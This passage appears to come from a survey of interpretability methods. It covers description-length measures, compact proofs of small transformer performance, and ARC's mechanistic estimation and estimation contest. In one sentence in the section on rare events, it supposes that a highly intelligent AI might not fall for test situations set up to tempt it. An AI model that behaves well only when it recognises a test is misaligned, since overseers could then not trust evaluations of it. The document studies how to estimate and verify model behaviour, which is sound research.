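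The theorem is also little help to parameter decomposition, which does not measure length in a general-purpose language. The method's results depend on α. If α is zero, it returns the whole network as one part, and if α is very large, every part has rank one. For a value in between, suppose there are 10,000 parts, and two of them, both of rank one, each appear in half the cases where the other does. Merging them shortens the description only if α is below about 6.6. Rank also depends on the network's layout. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a computation spread over two layers may count as more complex than the same computation in one.

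Such choices can decide which of two correct descriptions of the six-weight network counts as simpler. The weights into its two units form a rank-one matrix, which computes a − b and sends it to the first unit and its negative to the second. Under Braun and colleagues' formula, keeping this matrix whole takes α bits per input, while splitting it by unit takes α + 1, because the description must also specify which of the two parts is in use. The shortest description therefore treats the two units as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues found parts in their language model that did two unrelated jobs, one for positive inputs and one for negative, and regarded this as a fault. They added a penalty that slightly more than doubles when a part is used twice as often, which would favour splitting the six-weight network by unit.

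Bushnaq and colleagues write that they lack a principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a part is. They also point out that they want a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for it.

A short code may also be impossible to read. The output of a very good compression program looks random, because any pattern left in it could have been used to shorten it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that people be able to understand each feature separately, which concedes that length is not enough. Their code also records only which features are active and how large each one is. They acknowledge that someone still has to work out what each feature means, but the length doesn't include those meanings, so mislabelling every feature would not change it.

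Ordinary file compression raises a similar problem. Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 4 makes a copy of a network 75% shorter. If the network still works almost as well, the total length falls sharply, although we have learned only that the weights did not need to be so precise. A defender of description length can reasonably reply that an explanation should have to be shorter than the best general-purpose compression of the weights, so that rounding alone would earn no credit. That is a much harder test than being shorter than the original file, and a set of parts about as large as the original weights would probably fail it.

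Memorised random data presents the opposite problem, because someone may understand the network perfectly and still have no short description of it. Suppose a network has memorised 10,000 random facts, each with one of 16 labels. At 4 bits per label, the labels contain 40,000 bits, and no code can shorten random labels on average. The method of storing them may still be simple, like the recipes for computing weights in the fact-memorisation challenge.

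With the two-part code, such a recipe can shorten the description if the data to be sent are the network's weights. Copying 20,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 160,000 bits. A 2,000-bit recipe that computed the same weights from the facts would reduce the total to 42,000 bits, including the facts. But if the data are only the network's answers, the list of labels is already about as short as a description can be, and adding a correct account of how the network stores them makes it longer.

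## Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The formula |a − b| describes the outputs of the six-weight network in 40 bits, but it doesn't prove that the weights produce those outputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9 and count the right answers. Someone who knows what the two units do can give a shorter proof. If a is at least as large as b, then h₁ = a − b and h₂ = 0, so the output is a − b. If b is larger, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = b − a, so the output is b − a. This proof has two cases instead of 100, and it also covers pairs outside the tested range, such as 250 and 40.

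Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every input, so such a proof is no evidence of understanding. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% doesn't require looking at the network at all. Running it on half the inputs proves that the accuracy is at least 50%, if it gets them all right. An explanation is better than these proofs if it can guarantee nearly the network's real accuracy with far less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies philosophers' criteria for good explanations to interpretability, treats this as a test of accuracy and simplicity together.

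Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation of the network can therefore make the guarantee weak but not false. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They don't count the work of finding the proof, including any time spent studying the network.

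The length of a proof is a different measure from the number of bits in a description. A loop that repeats a step a million times takes only a few characters to write, but a proof that follows it step by step is very long.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

The network in the main experiment reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP.

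The answer comes from the last position, where the head scores each of the four numbers and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The scores hardly depend on the last number or on the order of the others. They rise with the size of the number being read, and each increase of one multiplies that number's attention by about 3.4. Given 12, 48, 50 and 47, the head gives about 90% of its attention to 50, 8% to 48, 2% to 47 and almost none to 12. It then copies the numbers it attends to by raising each one's output score according to its share of attention, so 50 gets the highest output score. The last number also slightly affects the output through a direct path that bypasses the head.

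Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000. The trained networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

### Proofs in order of cost

With 64 possible numbers in each of four places, brute force has to cover 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. For lists of 20 numbers, it would have to cover 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶.

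The next proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, relies on the network finding the answer by attending to one number. For the sequence 12, 48, 50, 47, the proof checks simpler sequences that have the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, such as 12, 12, 50, 47 and 48, 48, 50, 47. If the network answers 50 for all of these, it must also answer 50 for the original, because a mixture of 12 and 48 cannot push it further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. Each case is now defined by the largest number, the last number, the one other value and how often that value appears. There are at most 64³ × 4 cases, or about a million, and at most about 5 million for sequences of 20 numbers.

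To get below this, a proof cannot consider three numbers at once. The subcubic proofs rely on the head's attention to a number rising with the number's size, whatever the last number in the sequence is. When the other numbers are far enough below the largest, they get so little attention that the proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from them. The proof counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, about 6.9% of sequences were counted as wrong for this reason.

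Considering a network's parts separately weakens the guarantee further. Suppose one part adds 10 to a wrong answer's score when the largest number is odd and subtracts 10 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. Their total is always zero. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part gets a total of 20, because it treats the largest number as odd for one part and even for the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

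In the formulas below, v is the number of possible inputs at each position (64), K is the length of the list (4) and d is the number of activations for each token (32). The guarantees are averages over 151 networks.

| Proof | Cost grows in proportion to | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1) × K × d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³ × K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | v² × K² + v² × d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
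| Subcubic, with attention scores simplified | v² × K² + v × d² + v² × d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest check of attention scores | v² × K² + v × d + v² × d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The figure for brute force looks too high. The network has only about 8,300 weights, so running one sequence should take around 2¹⁶ operations, and running them all around 2⁴⁰. Even so, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% with 2²⁵ operations, while brute force could run only about 500 sequences with that many, which would guarantee 0.003%.

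The last two proofs use the most detailed knowledge of the mechanism. They treat the table of attention scores as rank one, so that a single measure of each number's size nearly determines its score. This approximation is very good because the table's main component is about 600 times as strong as the next. Yet these proofs save almost no computation overall. They reduce the computation needed to check the attention scores, but the amount needed to check the copying, v² × d, stays the same. Gross and colleagues could not shorten that part, and they suspect this is partly because they do not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using lists of only 32 activations.

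### Length, understanding and tightness

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, on lists of four. They worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed that the others behaved similarly. They then applied 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 subcubic variants. The variants combine ten ways of bounding errors in the attention scores with five ways of handling the direct path, each with or without the averaging trick. The mathematical argument holds for any weights, so they didn't have to write a new proof for each network. Each network had trained on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences, so the guarantees mostly concern inputs outside its training data.

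They also trained 604 networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% on these, and took less than two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take an estimated 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding separately from proof length by counting what they call unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. A table of attention scores for every pair of 64 numbers contains 4,096 unexplained dimensions. If the table is rank one, two lists of 64 numbers can rebuild it, which leaves 128. Brute force treats the whole network as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, so it leaves 2³⁰ unexplained. The cubic proof leaves about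 2¹⁴, and the subcubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

Shorter proofs therefore tend to leave less unexplained. This is partly true by construction, because both measures grow with the number of things a proof has to go through one by one. The count also assumes the proposed structure, so it cannot show whether an explanation is accurate.

Gross and colleagues also checked accuracy by comparing networks. The closer a network's attention scores are to rank one, the more accurate the rank-one explanation is for that network. Among proofs of similar length, networks with scores closer to rank one tended to get better guarantees. In one group of proofs, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees for lists of four, and between 22% and 42% in the other settings.

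Across all the proofs, however, more understanding goes with worse guarantees. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Among proofs of the same type, a more accurate explanation improves the guarantee. But the types that use more understanding are also shorter, and shortening a proof usually throws information away. A short proof with a guarantee of 70% can therefore reflect more understanding than a long one with a guarantee of 95%.

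The proofs taught the researchers some things about the network. For example, replacing the direct path's effect for each last number with the average effect barely changed the guarantee, so the path must depend very little on the last number. But the researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Small errors with no pattern

Suppose 100 parts of a network each add or subtract 0.01 from the score of a wrong answer, more or less at random. The typical total is about 0.1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake. But a proof has to allow for all 100 parts adding 0.01, for a total of 1, unless someone can show that this doesn't happen. Checking every combination would show it, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that much computation.

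This problem arises in practice with the attention scores in the network for lists of four, which are computed by multiplying four matrices. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like random numbers. They then needed to know how much these leftovers could change the difference between two attention scores. For comparison, the score normally rises by about 7 from one number to the next.

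| How the error is bounded | Largest possible error | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftover matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out only some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Combine worst cases one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The real error is harmless. But the proof in the earlier table that takes the least computation uses the bound of 97, so it can't rule out that the head attends as much to a number 14 below the largest as to the largest itself. The two largest of four random numbers are more than 14 apart in only about 36% of sequences, which is consistent with that proof's guarantee of 31.6%. With a bound of 2,732, a proof could not guarantee a correct answer on any sequence, since the numbers only go up to 63.

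The leftovers are not completely random. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random numbers of the same typical size, the largest error was about 1.31. With the actual leftovers, it was about four standard deviations higher. They suggest that training tolerates more error among large numbers because, when the largest number is high, the next one is more likely to be well below it. So some of what they called noise may have an explanation that nobody had used.

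### Explanations that are nearly right

Small gaps in an explanation matter much less in an ablation test than in a proof. According to the explanation of this network, the order of the numbers does not affect the attention scores. When the researchers set the part of the scores that depends on order to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by this test the explanation is practically perfect on this point. Causal scrubbing also measures an average result, whereas a proof in effect replaces everything unexplained with the worst values it could have.

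In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would have to describe the growth processes and also establish that nothing in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses. He says that essentially all the work in these proofs goes into such error terms, while checking the idealised version of the network takes very little.

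This strictness means that false hypotheses which pass causal scrubbing because their errors happen to cancel cannot get an undeserved guarantee from a proof. It also means that a true explanation can fail. If a proof guarantees only 30%, the score does not show whether the researchers misunderstood the network or understood it well but could not rule out an unlikely accumulation of errors.

Gross thinks nearly all existing interpretability work does terribly by this standard, which suits someone who wants certainty about what a network will never do. For someone who wants to discover how a network does something, he thinks the field is doing reasonably well. Researchers can soften the test by sampling some of the error terms instead of bounding them all, or by estimating performance without proof. They can also train the network further until the error terms shrink, but the proof then applies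 to the changed network rather than the original.

### From hand-written proofs to automatic ones

Gross and his collaborators have since written proofs for small networks that do modular addition and group operations, but they still had to devise each kind of proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. Once a general recipe exists for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it applies to any network that has a crosscoder.

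The recipe compares the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer:

error at this layer ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error

Here K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the error grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. A language model has many more than four layers, and the guarantees for full models are still vacuous, meaning they rule nothing out. The paper does report meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers.

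Part of the new error arises because several features can feed into the same unit. Applying ReLU to their sum can give a different result from applying it to each one and adding the results, so a proof cannot add up the features' separate effects. The recipe follows only the strongest feature at each unit and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total input from features. A training penalty raised this share to 80%, while the reconstruction loss rose by about 20%.

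The researchers then kept only the strongest feature at each unit in one layer. With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, and with a moderate penalty it preserved 63%. A stronger penalty made the full reconstruction much worse. At one setting, the reconstruction recovered only half as much of the loss as an ordinary crosscoder's did. Features that are easier to prove things about can therefore describe the network less accurately.

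*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification software for a different purpose. Its algorithms search image networks for circuits and prove that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous range of inputs, not just on the images tested. This guarantee is much stronger than that of an ordinary circuit search, but proving which parts are sufficient doesn't require explaining what they compute.

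In the 2025 interview, Gross did not expect useful proofs about large models as companies deploy them, apart from proofs that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few almost identical ones. He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses in which developers would accept the downsides of changing a model to make proofs about it possible.

### Proofs that a machine finds

One reason to want this test is that an AI system could work on it. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the same research team, lists as one goal a trustworthy automated method for finding explanations. A proof is a good target because a simple program can check it. The program rejects any proof with a false step, however convincing it sounds, whereas a language model that describes neurons can get high scores for false descriptions. AI systems already write machine-checked proofs in mathematics,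 so they may well find shorter proofs about networks than people have.

Filan told Gross he worried that if people trained a model to produce short proofs about GPT-4, he might read one and feel unenlightened. Gross agreed that this could happen, but argued that the proof would at least settle whether a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be translating the mathematics into terms a person can follow, and Gross was optimistic about solving it if the proof were short enough.

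A short proof with a strong guarantee does seem to show that the network has some regularity that makes the shortcut valid. But the length of a proof measures how long it takes to check, which can be very different from how hard it is to understand. The subcubic proofs, for example, include a table of how far the other numbers must be below the largest. Finding the table's entries can take longer than brute force, but this search adds almost nothing to the proof's length, because the proof only has to store the table and check that it works. Someone who reads the table learns which gaps are safe but not why. A machine could fill a proof with much larger tables, or with thousands of special cases that run quickly but share no common idea.

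A search for short proofs can also miss facts worth knowing. Gross and colleagues noticed that the attention score rises almost linearly with the size of the number. None of their proofs needed this fact, so, as they point out, nobody could expect an automated search to discover it.

A machine-found proof is therefore evidence about the network, and perhaps about the machine, but not yet evidence that any person understands. To show that they understood the proof, people would have to use it for something other than checking the guarantee, such as predicting that the network for lists of four will often make mistakes when all the numbers are very small.

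## Estimating performance without running the network

Compact proofs give weak guarantees mostly because they have to assume the worst about small errors, even errors that would normally almost cancel out. Someone who doesn't need a guarantee could instead estimate the likely total error.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes this second course in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof has to rule out every way a network's parts might interact, and proving that something has no hidden structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although the digits seem to follow no pattern. ARC would accept the estimate of one tenth, because it assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection,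 and then revises the estimate. For the network that finds the largest of several numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did, although an estimate, unlike a guarantee, can be too high.

### Deducing an average

ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, meaning that it deduces how a network performs from the network's structure and does not generalise from a sample of outputs. The six-weight network shows the difference. Suppose that a and b are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and that we want the network's average output. We could run it on N random pairs and take the average. The expected squared error of that average is

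expected squared error = variance of the output / N

The variance here is about 0.73, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.0085. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A mechanistic estimate doesn't require running the network. The variances of a and b add, so a − b is normal with variance 2. If a normal variable has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of σ/√(2π). With σ = √2, each unit's average activation is 0.564, and the average output is 1.128.

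Sampling is quick and accurate enough for most averages, but it works badly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate the three rates separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the flagged event even once would take about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC is mainly interested in events like an AI system causing a catastrophe. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, add that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations that people set up to tempt it, so a huge number of test runs might reveal nothing.

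ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it has firm views about particular cases. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate about 0.0001, counting the 100 known outputs of 1 and assuming an average of 0 over the rest of the roughly one million possible inputs, because nothing in the known structure connects the two groups. ARC believes that if the network outputs 1 on every input, there is a short explanation for this, but the estimator may not give an estimate of 1 without that explanation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same rule to every part of a network, so a correlation between two units on 100 sampled inputs doesn't count as evidence that they are correlated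 on other inputs.

### Competing with sampling

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude, such as 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten options. ARC therefore compares an estimate's squared error with that of sampling with the same amount of computation. An estimate for a single network may be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, for example copies of one network with noise added to their weights.

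ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For every architecture, it says, there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is a short piece of advice, with which the estimator meets three conditions for every N:

- it takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network N times;
- its expected squared error is at most the variance of the output divided by N;
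- it is mechanistic.

The advice is a description of the network's structure, and its length can be at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs but uses only the first ten bits, and 49% of the 1,024 possible ten-bit patterns make it output 1. The advice would include the fact that only the first ten bits matter, but not the 49% figure, which is an accident. The estimator would find that figure by running the network on all 1,024 patterns, which counts as mechanistic because the runs cover every case. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would have to assume that half of the remaining patterns give 1, and it would do only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC requires only that the estimator match sampling, but it expects an estimator that always does so to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure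 it can use.

The conjecture as stated so far has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, called the context, and averaging the error over random contexts. For the six-weight network, the context might be b, and the task would be to estimate the average output over the whole numbers a from 0 to 9. That average is 4.5 for b = 0 and 2.7 for b = 3, so advice that gives only the overall average, 3.3, is no longer enough. The advice could still list the answers for all ten values of b, but a realistic problem has far more contexts than the advice has room for.

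The advice also has to be findable, so in another version of the principle, a second algorithm follows the network's training and writes the advice as the weights change, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC allows the estimator to rely on this advice without being able to check it. Suppose that "training" consists of generating many random networks and keeping the one with the highest average output. An algorithm that followed this process could record that the network's average output is unusually high by chance, but it could not give a short proof of this from the weights.

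### Counting coincidences

ARC's other score, surprise accounting, measures an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs might have given TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR and not an AND adds 1 bit of explanation. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise per input falls to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the total of explanation and surprise falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits. Another 22 yes-or-no observations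 about the gates show that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half. A statement or its opposite is always TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

This resembles the two-part code, but it counts only details that had to come out right. The first half of the circuit contains 21 random choices about gates, which are not counted because the circuit would have output TRUE whatever they were. The second half had to match those choices, so the match is counted as part of the explanation.

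Under ARC's definition, which uses surprise accounting, someone fully understands a network if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of eight random networks takes 3 bits of optimisation, because 8 = 2³. Training applies many more bits, but never more than the weights contain. If a network has memorised random facts, there may be no explanation with less surprise than a lookup table, and ARC would then accept the table.

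### Ten weights and forty bits

ARC's clearest example of full understanding is a trained network with ten weights that outputs the position of the smaller of two numbers. ARC's hand-built version is always right, while the trained one gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. A good explanation of the trained network should account for that error rate.

Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. It adds no constants anywhere, so doubling both numbers never changes which units are active. If we plot the pairs (x₀, x₁) on a plane, the plane therefore divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the network is linear:

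Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive

ARC finds six wedges. In four of them only one unit is active after the second number, and the network is always right. The other two lie along the diagonal, where the numbers are nearly equal and both units are active. There the network changes its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, and not exactly where x₀ = x₁. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the line where Δ is zero is tilted away from the diagonal by about half of 1/2,048 radians in each wedge. Standard normal inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of the full circle between the two lines:

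error rate ≈ 2 × (½ × 1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

The surprise comes from four checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between units is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
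| Whether a₀ or a₁ is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in both diagonal wedges | 22 |

The first two rows make 14 bits, and the total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40. Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is practically exact. (The third row looks unnecessary, since the sizes in the second row already settle those four comparisons. Without it the total would be 36.)

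Whether this is full understanding depends on how many bits of optimisation selected the network, and nobody has measured that. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in the diagonal wedges, where most of the 40 bits come from. The ten weights, stored at 32 bits each, set an upper limit of 320 bits, but this is little help because an explanation with several times as much surprise would also be within it.

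The trained network for three numbers has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. It has so many wedges that ARC finds checking each one unsatisfactory, so the analysis uses approximate symmetries in the weights to group similar wedges. ARC made two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and both roughly match the accuracy measured by sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller network.

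Checking region by region soon becomes impractical as networks get deeper. If each further number in the list doubled the number of regions, a list of 30 numbers would have about a billion regions, each adding at least about one bit of surprise. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a longer list requires hardly any more weights. The surprise would therefore far exceed the number of bits in the weights, and the calculation would take longer than sampling. ARC has not produced an adequate estimate for its network with 432 weights.

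### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output for standard normal inputs. The networks have random weights and consist only of ReLU layers of equal width.

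The method extends the calculation for the six-weight network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for the activations in each layer in turn. After a ReLU, activations are no longer normal, and they are related to one another. In the six-weight network, for example, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. The algorithm therefore tracks statistics called cumulants. The first are averages, the next are variances and covariances, and later ones measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of activations with random weights, which makes its total nearly normal, so the first few orders of cumulants are usually enough.

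For a network of width n, one run takes about n² operations, and sampling to a squared error of ε² takes about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² if the depth is fixed and ε is small enough, making it about n times faster. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mostly use ReLU, which is not a polynomial. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling over computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error.

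The gains were even larger for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, such an event has a probability of one in 100 million. A million samples would have a 99% chance of not including it, and sampling would then estimate its probability as zero.

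The algorithm's main weakness is deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of n units, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of at most about (L/n)^K, times a constant that depends on K. If so, each further order divides the error by about 64 in a network with 4 layers of 256 units, but only by about 8 in one with 32 layers. Each further order usually multiplies the computation by n, so sampling soon becomes the better choice for the deeper network. Even when the algorithm performs fewer operations than sampling, it often takes longer to run because ARC has not optimised it for the hardware.

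None of this requires advice, because random weights contain no learned structure to describe. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems on which ARC has competed with sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, and these require no advice either. By ARC's definition, there is nothing to understand in a random network, because no optimisation selected it. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and ARC suspects that the advice would have to specify which ones to track. ARC has not yet shown how to write that advice for such networks.

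### The estimation contest

In June 2026, ARC launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods for random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts programming competitions, ran it. Each entry is a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every unit in the last layer. AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages over a very large sample and calculates

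score = squared error × max(0.1, computation used / computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. A program that uses half its allowance scores half its error, and one that uses a tenth scores a tenth of its error. Using less than a tenth does not reduce the score further. The rules allowed sampling, but Hilton, Christiano and Wu strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

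The first phase turned out otherwise. Its networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and the allowance was enough to run each of them on about 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". One participant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, reviewed the published write-ups with the help of a language model. These are some of the public scores:

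| Entry | Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader after rescoring | Not published | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi, best entry | Evenly spread inputs, with a partly mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
| AIcrowd's reference | Random sampling | 6.47 |
| Team Puffi, second method | Mechanistic | 16.5 |

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, explains the third row. Random inputs leave gaps in some directions and bunch together in others, so this entry spreads its inputs evenly, much as someone might test eight compass points instead of eight random directions. It then runs the network on all of them and averages the results. The score is less than a quarter of random sampling's, but the inputs are the same for every network, so choosing them takes no knowledge of the network at all.

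Many of the entries did use the weights. A common trick was to save computation by finding units that are nearly always inactive and skipping them. Team Puffi's best entry also estimated the average activations in an early layer mechanistically, compared them with the averages from its sample, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This reduced the squared error by about 18%. The same team's mechanistic method had a 77% lower error than a comparable version of ARC's algorithm, but its error was still about eight times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs. So the published entries succeeded mostly through better sampling, and using the network's structure helped less. The leading entry might be different, since its error is about a fifth of that from evenly spread inputs, but its method is unknown.

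Depth probably explains much of this. In jamesrahenry's tests, plain sampling and a simple mechanistic method given equal computation did about equally well on networks of the first phase's size, and the mechanistic method did better on wider ones. For the second phase, AIcrowd switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like ARC's more competitive. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry from that phase that takes 75% of its answer from a mechanistic estimate tracking covariances and 25% from sampling. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. As of early December, the organisers do not appear to have published final results for either phase, so it is unclear whether the change in network size put a mechanistic method first.

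The public scores need some caution. AIcrowd removed two entries that were far ahead of the rest, and jamesrahenry notes that nobody had explained how they worked. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another participant, marius_binner, pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, and suspected that its makers had fitted it to the public ones. A program that stored the answers for known networks would exploit the same loophole as advice that states the answer. AIcrowd's remedy also resembles ARC's, since it runs the entries on new random networks before awarding the score prizes.

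### A formal stand-in for "mechanistic"

ARC wants more than a low score, so its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. The guidelines give less weight to heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code from language models. ARC awards this prize at its own discretion because it cannot yet write down a rule that separates mechanistic methods from the rest.

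Sampling's squared error falls as 1/N, so its sum over all N grows without limit. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that some mechanistic estimator can always keep the same sum finite for its own errors, which requires them to fall only slightly faster than 1/N. They had hoped this would give AI systems a rule for searching for estimators without judging what counts as mechanistic. After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and ARC verified it in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle.

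The rule would have had another problem even if the conjecture had been true. Using evenly spread inputs, like those in the contest, often keeps the sum finite too, but it is not a mechanistic method.

### Understanding without a person

ARC could succeed completely without anyone having any idea how the network works. One algorithm would write advice while the network trains, and another would turn the advice into accurate estimates. *Competing with sampling* accepts this outcome. It predicts that the structure of most networks will be too complex for people to understand fully, and it allows the advice to be as long and as hard to read as the network. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not" interpretability.

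This would not be understanding on de Regt's or Wilkenfeld's account, because both depend on what a person can do with an explanation. ARC can reply that the estimates only need to be accurate for its purpose, which does not require a person's insight. Winer describes the plan as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

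People would still need a reason to trust the estimate. They can check it against sampling when the event is common, but the method is most valuable for events too rare to sample. They also could not check it by reading the advice, and the estimator may be unable to verify the advice either. ARC's answer is that solving the version with findable advice would guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness in training. Such a theorem could justify trusting an estimate that nobody can follow, but ARC has so far proved results of this kind only for problems that involve no learning.

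The estimate for the ten-weight network is short enough for a person to follow. Someone who has worked through the six wedges knows that the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, and could write down a pair that it gets wrong, which they couldn't do from the error rate alone.

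## When incompatible explanations pass the same test

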